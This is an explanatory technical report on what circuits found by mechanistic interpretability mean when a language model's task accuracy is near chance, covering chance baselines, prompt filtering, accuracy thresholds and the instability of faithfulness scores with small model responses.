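# Circuits for tasks a model barely performs: what they mean when accuracy is near chance

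## What a circuit is, and four ways to score at chance

In mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, a circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose is responsible for a given behaviour. Researchers have described circuits that language models use to pick the right name to end a sentence, complete a span of years or track which object is in which box. The models in these studies are usually good at the task. What a circuit means is less clear when the model does little better than guessing. The circuit could be part of an ability that its answers don't show, it could produce some other behaviour, or it could be an artefact of the search. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases, because networks that work very differently can all score 50%.

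### How researchers find a circuit

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the recipient, rather than "John", the giver. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, does this. They found 26 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another, that together find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred, others make later heads attend less to it, and a last group copies "Mary" to the output.

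To search for such a structure, researchers treat the network as a graph. Its nodes are the attention heads and the MLPs (blocks that process each position separately), and each edge carries one node's output to a later node's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and defines a task as a set of prompt pairs and a metric. In each pair, the clean prompt calls for the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt differs in the information that determines the answer. For IOI, the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The metric for IOI is the logit (the model's raw score for a possible next word) of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

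The corrupted prompt determines which components the search can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of two prompts, one asking which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asking the same about Joe Biden. Copying activations from one run into the other (activation patching) reveals components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that register that the answer should be a country, since those behave alike on both prompts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, write that the corrupted input largely defines the task.

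Ablation means replacing a component's activation with an uninformative value, which can be zero, an average, or the component's activation on the corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues found that using zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. This kind of average removes whatever varies with the names but keeps whatever is constant, such as the fact that a head outputs some name.

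Testing an edge directly takes a separate run of the model with that edge corrupted, which is slow when there are tens of thousands of edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates every edge's effect from two forward passes and one backward pass. For each edge, it multiplies the change in activation between the clean and corrupted prompts by a gradient, the rate at which the metric responds to small changes in the receiving component's input. When the gradient is near zero at the clean prompt, EAP gives the edge a score near zero even if the edge matters. Hanna and colleagues introduced a variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. They used five blends.

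The last step is to select the edges. Researchers average each edge's attribution score over all the prompts, rank the edges and keep the highest. According to *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), researchers usually keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that recovers a target share of the model's behaviour, generally at least 80%, on prompts held back from the search. Hanna and colleagues aimed to recover 85% with 1–2% of the edges, and chose them with a greedy search because it gave better circuits than a plain ranking. They used absolute scores, so the circuit can also include edges that push towards the wrong answer. They note that ranking by signed score would give a circuit that performs better but leaves out components that matter because they hurt performance.

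The ranking does not depend on the model being right. Some edges rank highest even when every score is tiny, so a researcher who keeps a fixed number of edges will get a circuit regardless of how well the model performs the task.

### Chance level, margin, faithfulness and necessity

The chance level of a task is the accuracy of the best strategy that ignores the input. With equal numbers of true and false statements it is 50%; if 70% of the statements are true, always answering "true" scores 70%. The chance level also depends on what counts as a right answer. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scored the recipient above the giver 99.3% of the time over 100,000 examples, where chance is 50%. Mueller and colleagues took the same model's most likely next word from the whole vocabulary as its answer and report 92% on their own IOI prompts, where chance is close to zero. *Reading Task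 Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives 79.7% for another run. Normalised accuracy, which sets chance at 0 and a perfect score at 1, adjusts for the different chance levels behind such figures, but prompts and scoring rules still differ.

The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. Accuracy depends only on its sign. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to accuracy for exploratory work, because a component can contribute substantially to the correct answer without making it the top one, and accuracy then doesn't change. They also warn of a false positive. A corrupted run tends to put high probability on the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's score and look like an improvement.

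Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. The IOI circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56. Necessity is how much the behaviour degrades when researchers ablate the circuit and keep the rest. A component can look important by one measure and dispensable by the other. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that changing the output by intervening on components doesn't show that they are necessary or that no other components would have the same effect.

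### Four models that score 50%

Suppose four models take the same test and each gets half the answers right. Each prompt is a statement, and the model answers "true" or "false". Half the statements are true, and the word "not" appears in half of the true statements and half of the false ones. The score is the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false", so the model answers "true" whenever the score is above zero.

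| Model | Score on true statements | Score on false statements | Average margin | Chance that a true statement outscores a false one (a tie counts half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +2 | 0 | 50% |
| B | scattered around 0 | scattered around 0 | about 0 | about 50% |
| C | +2, or −2 with "not" | +2, or −2 with "not" | 0 | 50% |
| D | +3 | +1 | +1 | 100% |

Model A answers "true" to everything and its score never changes, so patching between a true and a false statement has no overall difference to trace. Single edges may still get attribution scores if two paths respond to the statement and cancel each other out, but the output doesn't differ between the statements. Zero ablation could find the component that holds the score at +2. That would help explain why the model answers "true", but not how it tells true statements from false ones, because it doesn't distinguish them. Constant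 answers are also a problem in real evaluations. *GeoContext* (2026), a study of whether vision-language models can verify the location of a photograph, rejects raw accuracy because a model that always answers "no" is right on every trial with a wrong location, even though it has no spatial discrimination.

Model B's answers are noise. A network with fixed weights gives the same scores to the same prompt, so the noise has to come from accidents of wording that follow no rule, or from random sampling of the answer. If it comes from wording, patching will show effects on individual prompts, some of them large. These effects have no common direction, so they average out over many prompts, but over a few dozen they average out only in part, and the remainder can look like a weak circuit. Accuracy also varies by chance. On 100 prompts, B gets between 40% and 60% right about 96 times in 100. A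 circuit that reproduced B's scores would describe only how the network responds to accidents of wording.

Model C answers "false" if the statement contains "not" and "true" otherwise. It is right about "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" and wrong about "Paris is in Italy" and "Paris is not in Italy". C has a real mechanism, which detects "not" and passes the result to the output, but whether a search finds it depends on the pairs of prompts. If the corrupted prompt swaps France for Italy, C's score does not change and patching finds nothing. If the corrupted prompt adds "not", the score drops by 4 every time. But when the score is measured as correct answer minus wrong answer, that drop becomes a loss on the statements about France and a gain on those about Italy, so the attribution scores cancel in the average even though the mechanism works on every prompt. A researcher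 who used only true statements and their negations would see C get everything right and would wrongly conclude that it judges truth, when it only detects "not".

Model D also answers "true" to everything, but it scores +3 on true statements and +1 on false ones. Its score is a constant bias of +2 plus a signal of +1 or −1, so it would make no mistakes if the dividing line were at 2 instead of 0. Swapping France for Italy changes the score by 2 points, always in the right direction, and the bias cancels because it is the same on both prompts. The search can therefore find a real mechanism for the task in a model whose accuracy is exactly at chance. The circuit's own accuracy may then depend on the type of ablation. If the bias comes from a component outside the circuit, replacing that component's output with its average preserves the bias, and the circuit answers "true" to everything, as the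 full model does. Replacing the output with zero removes the bias, which leaves scores of +1 and −1, and the circuit answers every prompt correctly.

Signal detection theory has standard terms for the difference between A and D. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines sensitivity as the distance between the scores for the two kinds of case, in units of their spread. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. A has no sensitivity, while D separates the two kinds completely but has its threshold in the wrong place. This difference shows only in the scores. *GeoContext* computes sensitivity from the rates at which a model answers "yes", and A and D look identical on those rates. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests whether language models can tell AI-written texts from human ones, computes it from how well the underlying scores rank the two kinds of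 text, and a measure of that sort does identify D (the last column of the table). It also shifts the models' bias on purpose, by reversing the order of the answer options or by stating that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts come from an AI. Neither change should affect sensitivity, so the method would also suit a model suspected of being a D.

### Explaining the output and explaining the task

A circuit can be a real part of how the model produces its output without being a mechanism for the task the researchers named. For D the circuit can be both, while for C it is real but misnamed. A circuit in A could explain a constant output, and one in B could explain outputs that depend on accidents of wording, but neither would be a mechanism for judging truth.

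In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make a good argument that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided correct answers, because wrong predictions need interpreting as much as right ones and the labels bring in human ideas of what the model should be doing. By this standard, C's detector of "not" is a good result. Most circuit studies do use the labels, since their metric is the correct answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. Mueller and colleagues found that "faithfulness" was being used for two aims, locating the components that raise performance and locating every component with a strong effect, good or bad. They now score the two separately. In C, no component raises performance over the whole test, but the detector of "not" strongly affects every answer.

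Mueller and colleagues nonetheless hold that a model should generally be able to do a task well before a mechanistic analysis of it means much. Rai and colleagues write that circuit study is "only meaningful for behaviors the model reliably exhibits". Taken literally, that would include A and C, whose behaviour is completely reliable. In practice they restrict each model to tasks on which it has reasonable accuracy, which excludes all four. The restriction is a sensible default, since a researcher seldom knows in advance what rule a model like C is following and would probably name its circuit after the task. But it also excludes every model like D.

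A circuit's name can also be wrong when the model's accuracy is good. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with entity binding, the task of recalling which object is in which box, and ran one circuit search over the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, where 1 means a full match with the model. Yet a circuit found using addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and one found using entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. Most of the mixed circuit's edges came from one or the other of these separate circuits, so the search had combined two mechanisms, and the faithfulness score did not reveal this.

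Even the IOI circuit's rule doesn't match the task exactly, because it relies on the giver's name occurring twice. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. The rule gives the right answer on nearly all ordinary IOI prompts, whereas model C's rule does so half the time.

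## How studies choose tasks, and what an accuracy threshold does

Many circuit studies never deal with near-chance performance because they filter out tasks or prompts before searching for a circuit. Some exclude a task for any model whose accuracy on it is too low, which limits the behaviours they can find circuits for. Others keep the task but discard the prompts that the model answers wrongly. This changes the data used in the search and, when accuracy is near chance, can make noise look like a mechanism.

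### The rules in use

MIB has the most explicit rule. The benchmark focuses on pairs of model and task with at least 75% accuracy, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the report of a competition that used MIB and had the same focus. MIB compares methods for finding circuits on four kinds of task: IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (with the answer in the prompt), and grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an Easy and a Challenge part. It uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Every prompt has a fixed corrupted partner, so all methods are compared on the same contrast, and each method produces circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model.

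The competition has results for 11 of the 20 possible pairs of four models and five tasks (counting addition and subtraction as one task and the two parts of ARC as two). All four models have results on IOI, three on the colour questions and two on ARC Easy, but only Llama-3.1 8B has results on arithmetic and ARC Challenge. GPT-2 small has results only on IOI. Mueller and colleagues also filter by prompt in MIB's second track, which tests whether a given place in the model holds a given variable, by dropping the prompts that the model gets wrong.

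Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, are much more permissive. They extracted circuits from five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks and kept all 30 model-task pairs, using 1,000 prompts per task whether or not the model answered them correctly. They set no numerical cut-off and state only, in a footnote, that every model is above chance. The lowest accuracy among the pairs is 57%.

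Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) used the strictest filter on prompts in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. They looked for the circuit that makes a model favor an animate noun after "The victim was examined by the" and an inanimate one after "The victim was blinded by the". A model succeeds on such a pair only if it favors the right kind of noun after both prompts. The four models succeeded on 45% to 50% of 9,532 pairs, compared with 25% for random answers. The researchers kept only the pairs on which the model succeeded, which they call standard practice. They then required a minimum difference between the two prompts to select high-confidence examples. They used 500 of the remaining pairs to find each circuit and the rest to evaluate it.

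A study can also apply an accuracy threshold after choosing its tasks. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trains models so that a behaviour runs through fewer edges. It uses four behaviours, chosen because they come with matched clean and corrupted prompts that have different answers. It then requires each circuit to come within 5 percentage points of the whole network's accuracy.

These studies differ enough that one would include a given weak task, another would exclude it, and a third would include it with half its prompts removed. They are too few to establish what the whole field does.

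### Two scores of 57%

Li and Subramani report two identical scores that show why raw accuracy can mislead. Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, gets 57% on ARC Challenge, a set of four-option questions. Its instruct version, which Google trained further to follow instructions, gets 57% on Boolean Logic, where the model evaluates expressions such as "true and (false or true)". If the right answers are spread evenly, chance is 25% on ARC Challenge and 50% on Boolean Logic. Normalised accuracy is then (0.57 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.43, for ARC Challenge and (0.57 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.14, for Boolean Logic.

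Normalised accuracy can be read as the share of prompts a model solves, assuming it guesses at random on the rest. If it solves a share *k* and is right at the chance level *b* on the others, its accuracy is *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*, so *k* = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*). On this reading, Gemma 2 2B would solve 43% of the ARC questions, and its instruct version would solve 14% of the Boolean ones. Real models don't divide prompts this neatly, since a model that can rule out two of four options will be right half the time on questions it can't solve. But the formula puts tasks with different numbers of options on one scale.

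| Model | ARC Challenge, raw | ARC Challenge, normalised | Boolean Logic, raw | Boolean Logic, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 57% | 0.43 | 64% | 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 77% | 0.69 | 57% | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69% | 0.59 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 76% | 0.68 | 66% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 0.79 | 88% | 0.76 |

The raw figures are from Li and Subramani. The normalised figures are this report's own calculations, using chance levels of 25% for ARC Challenge and 50% for Boolean Logic. Three of the five models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B) have higher raw scores on Boolean Logic but higher normalised scores on ARC Challenge.

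A single cut-off on raw accuracy has the same problem. MIB's 75% corresponds to a normalised accuracy of 0.67 on a four-choice task but only 0.50 on a balanced two-way task. This cut-off would remove six of Li and Subramani's 30 model-task pairs, four on Boolean Logic and two on ARC Challenge. A cut-off at a normalised accuracy of 0.5 would readmit Llama-3.2-3B on ARC Challenge but still exclude the four Boolean Logic pairs.

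### Which guess to compare with

The figure of 0.14 is right only if the Boolean answers are balanced. If 57% of the expressions were true, the instruct model could get its score by always answering "true", and its normalised accuracy would be 0. On a test where 80% of the correct answers are the same, a model that always gave that answer would pass MIB's 75% threshold. So the baseline has to be the share of the most common correct answer in the test set, and counting how often the model gives each answer also helps.

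Constant answers are common enough to matter. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, tested 54 open-weight models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. They studied behaviour, not circuits. In one task, the n-back, a model reads a sequence of letters and decides for each whether it matches the letter two or three places earlier. Sixteen of the 54 models gave the same answer almost every time. Hou and colleagues score this task by sensitivity instead of accuracy, so a constant answer scores zero. For a word-recognition task, they average the accuracies for each class of item, so a constant answer to a two-way question gets 50% however unevenly the items are split between classes.

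The score also depends on whether the model's answer is its top choice from the whole vocabulary or from only the listed options. Mueller and colleagues report both. On ARC, GPT-2 small gets 3% with the whole vocabulary, far below the 25% from repeating one letter, presumably because it seldom answers with a letter. With only the listed options it gets 23%, which is about chance. On IOI, Llama-3.1 8B gets 69% with the whole vocabulary and 100% with only the names, so it always ranks the recipient above the giver but often ranks some other word above both. The competition kept Llama-3.1 8B on IOI, which suggests that the 75% rule applies to the choice among listed answers.

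The restricted choice is the better test for most circuit searches, because the search metric is a logit difference between two such answers. A study that screens models by their top word and then searches with a logit difference could exclude Llama-3.1 8B from IOI for a problem that doesn't affect the search. Senthil Kumar compares the right token with a fixed list of alternatives. Li and Subramani use the whole vocabulary for both steps. They count the top token as the answer and search with the log-probability of the right token.

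### Beating chance and doing the task

A binomial test can show whether a score is above chance by calculating how often guessing would do at least as well. If a model guesses on a balanced two-way task with *n* prompts, the number of right answers has a mean of *n*/2 and a standard deviation of √*n*/2. To pass a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, a model has to get at least 113 right out of 200 (56.5%), 527 out of 1,000 (52.7%) or 5,083 out of 10,000 (50.8%). These thresholds and the other probabilities in this part are this report's own calculations. Gemma's instruct version passes easily on Boolean Logic if the answers are balanced, since guessing would get 570 or more right out of 1,000 less than once in 100,000 attempts.

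A model can pass a significance test against chance without performing the task. A model that gets 527 out of 1,000 right knows only about 5% of the answers, if it guesses whenever it doesn't know. The accuracy needed to pass also falls as the number of prompts rises, so with enough prompts even a tiny advantage is enough. That advantage could come from a word that happens to be slightly more common in true statements than in false ones. Model C, which only detects "not", would pass on any large test set where "not" and falsehood occur together slightly more often than they would by chance.

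Failing the test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability, especially with few prompts. MIB's test sets for the colour questions have 50 prompts each. On a balanced two-way task with 50 prompts, a model needs 32 right answers to pass, and one whose true accuracy is 57% would pass only about one time in five. A fixed cut-off is also subject to sampling error. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would score at least 75% on 50 prompts about 22% of the time.

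The test also assumes that the prompts are independent. A thousand prompts made by filling a few templates with different names contain less information than a thousand unrelated ones, so the threshold should be higher. And if a study runs the test on 30 model-task pairs, one or two will pass by luck even if every model is guessing.

Studies could reasonably use the binomial test to decide whether the answers contain anything to explain, and normalised accuracy with a confidence interval to measure how much. The 75% rule is a convention, since no theory establishes how high normalised accuracy must be before a model "performs" a task. Neither the binomial test nor normalised accuracy can distinguish model D from chance, because it scores exactly 50% on any number of balanced prompts.

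### What is left after dropping the wrong answers

Keeping only the right answers doesn't give a clean sample when accuracy is near chance, because most of those answers are lucky, meaning that they came from an accident of wording, as in model B. Take a model that scores 55% on a balanced two-way task, and suppose again that it either solves an item or guesses. It solves 10% of the items and guesses on the other 90%, getting half of those right. Of every 55 right answers, 45 are therefore lucky, or about 82%. By the same calculation, the two scores of 57% differ: about 75% of the instruct model's right answers on Boolean Logic would be lucky, compared with about 25% of Gemma 2 2B's on ARC Challenge. All the figures here are this report's own calculations.

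Keeping only the prompts a model answers correctly also inflates its average logit difference. Suppose the model has no ability at the task, and its logit differences are pure noise, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of them are positive, and those average √(2/π), or about +0.8, which a researcher could mistake for ability. Testing the circuit on held-out prompts won't reveal the mistake if the researcher has filtered those too, because they will also average about +0.8. Unfiltered prompts would reveal it, since their average is 0.

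A circuit search on the filtered prompts would find components that seem to help. Suppose the margin is a sum of independent, normally distributed contributions, one from each component. Each contribution averages 0 over all prompts. But a component that supplies a fraction *v* of the margin's variance averages 0.8*v* over the prompts with a positive margin, so one that supplies a quarter of the variance averages +0.2. Every noisy component therefore seems to help, and the noisiest seems to help most. A real network is more complicated, but the filter biases the scores in the same direction.

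| Accuracy, balanced two-way task | Right answers that are lucky | Average margin, all prompts | Average margin, right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 55% | 82% | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| 75% | 33% | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 11% | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| 99% | 1% | 2.33 | 2.35 |

The lucky share is calculated by assuming that the model either knows the answer or guesses, and the margins by assuming normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 around a fixed average. At 99% accuracy, roughly where GPT-2 small is on IOI, the filter makes almost no difference. At 55%, it multiplies the average margin by nearly seven, to 0.85, which is close to the filtered average of 0.80 for a model with no signal.

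Punzo and colleagues are in the middle of this range. Their models succeed about twice as often as random answers would, so there is something to explain. On the know-or-guess reading, 34% to 41% of the pairs they kept would be lucky guesses. That reading may not fit their task, though, because a pair can fail for another reason. Their score is the average logit of over 400 animate nouns minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate ones. It has to be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. If a model gives animate nouns higher logits in general, as model D does, a pair that scores +3 on the clean prompt and +1 on the corrupted one fails, even though the model separates the prompts by 2 points in the right direction. Such a pair would have met the further requirement, a difference of more than 0.5 between the prompts.

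Punzo and colleagues compared their circuits with randomly chosen edges, which recovered almost none of the behaviour. This is useful evidence that the ranking picked out influential edges, but it wouldn't reveal whether the filter had created the signal, because the components that carry the most noise would also beat random ones on the filtered prompts. Comparing the circuit with the model on all 9,532 pairs would be a better check, because it would show whether the circuit describes the model's behaviour overall or only the cases where it succeeds.

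### Whether to set a threshold

An accuracy threshold makes practical sense because circuit searches can take a lot of compute, which is better used where there is a behaviour to find. Senthil Kumar ran ACDC, a method that removes edges one after another and measures the effect, on only 8 of his 32 combinations of task and model because of the compute it required.

A benchmark has a further reason to avoid tasks the model barely performs, since its purpose is to compare methods. A method that finds no circuit in a model that solves the task has probably failed, but in a model with 52% accuracy there may be no circuit to find. Comparing models is also harder if one of them is guessing, because a difference between their circuits is then weak evidence about how models solve the task. Criteria that work for tasks the model does well can also become too easy to meet. Under a rule like Senthil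 Kumar's, which lets the circuit lose 5 percentage points of accuracy, a circuit that always answers "true" would count as good enough for a model with 55% accuracy on a balanced true/false task.

An accuracy threshold biases the collection of known circuits towards mechanisms that succeed. It leaves few examples of mechanisms that fail, are only partly formed, or work but are followed by a badly placed decision threshold, as in model D. MIB's circuit-model distance, which measures how closely a circuit matches the whole model, could handle some of these cases, and Arad and colleagues suggest using it for unwanted behaviour too. But the 75% rule excludes any task on which a model is mostly wrong. It also ties task difficulty to model size, since MIB's hardest tasks have results only for its largest model, so the benchmark can't show whether a method does badly on ARC Challenge because of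 the task or the model.

An accuracy threshold can change a study's findings as well as its scope. Hou and colleagues found that models recalled fewer letters than people did in a memory task that alternates letters with equations, but this deficit disappeared among the models that reached a minimum level on that task. The models also gave more false alarms than people on the n-back, and this difference remained when Hou and colleagues removed the 16 models that gave nearly constant answers. They report results for all models and then for those that pass, which is more informative than reporting only the second group.

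High accuracy also doesn't guarantee a meaningful circuit. All five of Li and Subramani's models score 100% on IOI, but ablating the neuron-level circuit they found for it left accuracy unchanged. For circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs selected with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on average by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits. An accuracy threshold, which tests only the model's answers, would have removed few of these model-task pairs.

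For a task with paired prompts, an inclusion rule could compare the clean and corrupted prompts, as the circuit search does. A researcher would count the pairs in which the score moves in the right direction from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, regardless of whether either score is above zero, instead of counting right answers. With pairs that swap France for Italy, a binomial test on that count would accept model D and usually reject the other three.

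## What circuit scores measure when the model's signal is weak

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how much of the model's response to the clean prompt it reproduces. This works well when the model performs the task well. When the model's score hardly changes between the clean and corrupted prompts, the usual measure divides by a number close to zero and can return almost any value. The common alternatives avoid the division, but several of them score an empty circuit highly.

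### The faithfulness ratio

The usual measure is normalised faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m_M − m_0)

Here m_M is the full model's average metric on the clean prompts, m_C is the average for the circuit with everything else ablated, and m_0 is the average with the whole model ablated. If ablation means substituting activations from the corrupted prompt, m_0 is the model's score on the corrupted prompt. F is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the whole model, but it can be above 1 if the circuit overshoots the model's score, or below 0 if the circuit moves the output the wrong way.

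The denominator is the full change in the model's score between the clean and corrupted prompts. Model A from the opening section and Model D both have an accuracy of 50%, but their denominators differ. With "Paris is in France" as the clean prompt and "Paris is in Italy" as the corrupted one, Model A, which scores +2 on everything, has a denominator of 2 − 2 = 0, so F is undefined. Model D, which scores +3 on true statements and +1 on false ones, has a denominator of 3 − 1 = 2. A circuit in Model D that scored +2.5 on the clean prompt would have an F of (2.5 − 1) / 2 = 0.75, which can be interpreted as usual.

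The formula can also be written as F = 1 + (m_C − m_M) / (m_M − m_0). The instability comes from the second term, which is the circuit's error divided by the model's response. An error of 0.1 logits shifts F by 0.05 if the response is 2 logits, by 1 if it is 0.1, and by 10 if it is 0.01.

Large shifts like these can be accurate. If the model's true response is 0.1, a circuit that is off by 0.1 has an error as large as the signal, and an F of 0 or 2 correctly reflects that. But the shifts can also mislead, because researchers estimate the response from a limited number of prompts. Suppose the response varies between prompt pairs with a standard deviation of 1, so that its average over 100 pairs has a standard error of 0.1. If the true average is 2, as for model D, the estimate will usually be within 10% of it. If the true average is 0.1, the estimate could easily be 0.02 or 0.25, and about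 one time in six it will be negative, which reverses the sign of F. Fieller's theorem, a standard result on ratios of averages, implies that the 95% confidence interval for such a ratio is finite only if the denominator differs significantly from zero at the 5% level.

Noise that affects the circuit and the model equally distorts F less. A circuit that matched the model exactly on every prompt would have an F of 1 for any nonzero denominator, however small, but small circuits rarely match the model that closely.

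So whether F can be interpreted depends on the size of the model's response relative to its noise, not on accuracy. A weak response can be good enough with more data. If the response averages 0.1 and has a standard deviation of 1, 2,500 pairs bring the standard error down to a fifth of the average response, though it would take 40,000 to match the precision that model D gets from 100 pairs. A model with high accuracy can also have a small response if the corrupted prompt leaves enough information to find the answer.

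### Extreme scores in practice

Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. *Query Circuits* gives three examples with all the numbers that go into F. The examples use Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four-option marketing questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. The corrupted prompt keeps the options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The metric is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

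| | Model, clean | Model, corrupted | Response | Circuit | F | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (5,000 edges) | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| Question 2 (250,000 edges) | 0.17 | 0.39 | −0.22 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| Question 3 (5,000 edges) | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.43 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

The values of F differ slightly from what the rounded figures give. Only Question 1 is a clear case of a small denominator. The model leans slightly away from the right answer and the circuit leans slightly towards it. The gap between them is a modest 0.14, but it is larger than the model's response of 0.12. On Question 2, the model does better without the question than with it, so the denominator is negative, and a circuit that does worse than the model scores above 1. On Question 3, the response is large and the F of −1.57 is fair, because the circuit favours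 the wrong options where the model is nearly certain of the right one.

These prompts also show that accuracy and response are different. On Question 3, the model favours the right option by 0.53 even without seeing the question, which Wu and Barez suggest could come from a preference for certain answer positions. This 0.53 lead helps the model answer correctly but adds nothing to the denominator.

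The replacement score, normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF), is 1 − |1 − F|, with negative values set to 0. It penalises overshooting and undershooting equally, and one odd prompt can't dominate an average. This improves on F for tasks of mixed difficulty. On IOI, F mostly stayed between 0 and 1, but on MMLU's astronomy questions it fluctuated widely as the circuits grew, even when averaged over all 152 questions.

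NDF still has the same denominator, however. If a model's response is 0.01, any circuit that misses by 0.01 or more gets 0. On a task where most responses are that small, nearly every circuit would score 0, which would look like a failed search even if the circuits were very close to the model. Random circuits, meanwhile, can score above 0, and averaged about 0.1 to 0.2 on MMLU and ARC Challenge. The options remain in both prompts, so even a poor circuit sometimes comes close to the model's output by chance. Because NDF is never negative, large misses don't cancel out these matches in the average.

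Wu and Barez also improved the circuits by finding one for the question and one for each of nine paraphrases, then keeping whichever scored highest on the original question. With 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model, these circuits averaged an NDF of about 0.6 on MMLU. Keeping the best of ten would inflate any score, but that doesn't explain the whole result, because the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits exceeded 50,000 edges.

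Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced extreme scores on single prompts to the denominator more systematically. They measured unfaithfulness, |1 − F|, on tasks such as subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses between singular and plural verbs. The extremes remained when they found a separate circuit of about 800 edges for each prompt, so they do not arise only because a circuit averaged over many prompts fits some of them badly. For one sentence template in GPT-2 small, most of these circuits had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. On that prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 with a larger circuit.

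The worst scores usually came from prompts where the model's response was near zero. But the absolute gap between circuit and model, |m_C − m_M|, tended to be smaller on those prompts, so the circuits with the worst scores were often closer to the model's output than those with good scores.

Wu and colleagues found another reason for the pattern. On prompts with a weak response, the edge scores are more even, so a circuit of a fixed size captures a smaller share of the total. When the response is stronger, the most important edges contribute much more and the rest change little. These trends held for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks.

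They conclude that the variation between prompts is largely benign. That seems right for their tasks, where the models very rarely responded in the wrong direction. It is less reassuring for a task near chance, where most prompts could be weak. If edge scores are flat on most prompts, a small circuit leaves out much of what the model is doing, so the poor score is only partly an artefact of the division.

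Wu and colleagues also recommend dividing the circuit's total response by the model's total response, instead of averaging the ratios for individual prompts. Suppose the model's response is 4 logits on one prompt and 0.02 on another, and the circuit's responses are 3.6 and 0.22. The two ratios are 0.9 and 11, which average about 6, while the ratio of the totals is 3.82 / 4.02, or 0.95. The ratio of the totals is far more sensible, since the circuit is within 0.4 logits of the model on both prompts. But using totals helps only if the model responds strongly to some prompts, because otherwise its total is small too.

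Hanna and Mueller (2024) averaged the ratios in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, which studies sentences with a temporary ambiguity. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma (he signed the bill) or with "was" (he signed, and the bill was something). Neither continuation is the correct answer, so this isn't a test of a near-chance model, but the scoring problem is similar. Their circuits in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, consist of features, which are activation patterns extracted by a second network called a sparse autoencoder. A circuit of 65 features had a faithfulness of 3.48 on sentences of this type, and one of 155 features had a faithfulness of 0.20 on a related type.

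Hanna and Mueller think the score of 3.48 means the circuit lacks many of the features that favour the comma, so the push towards "was" goes unopposed. Faithfulness moved slowly and unevenly towards 1 as they added features, which fits this account, although any circuit's faithfulness approaches 1 as it grows into the whole model. A few small denominators could also produce such a score. If 23 of the 24 sentences of this type had a ratio of 1, a ratio of about 60 for the remaining sentence would bring the average to 3.48.

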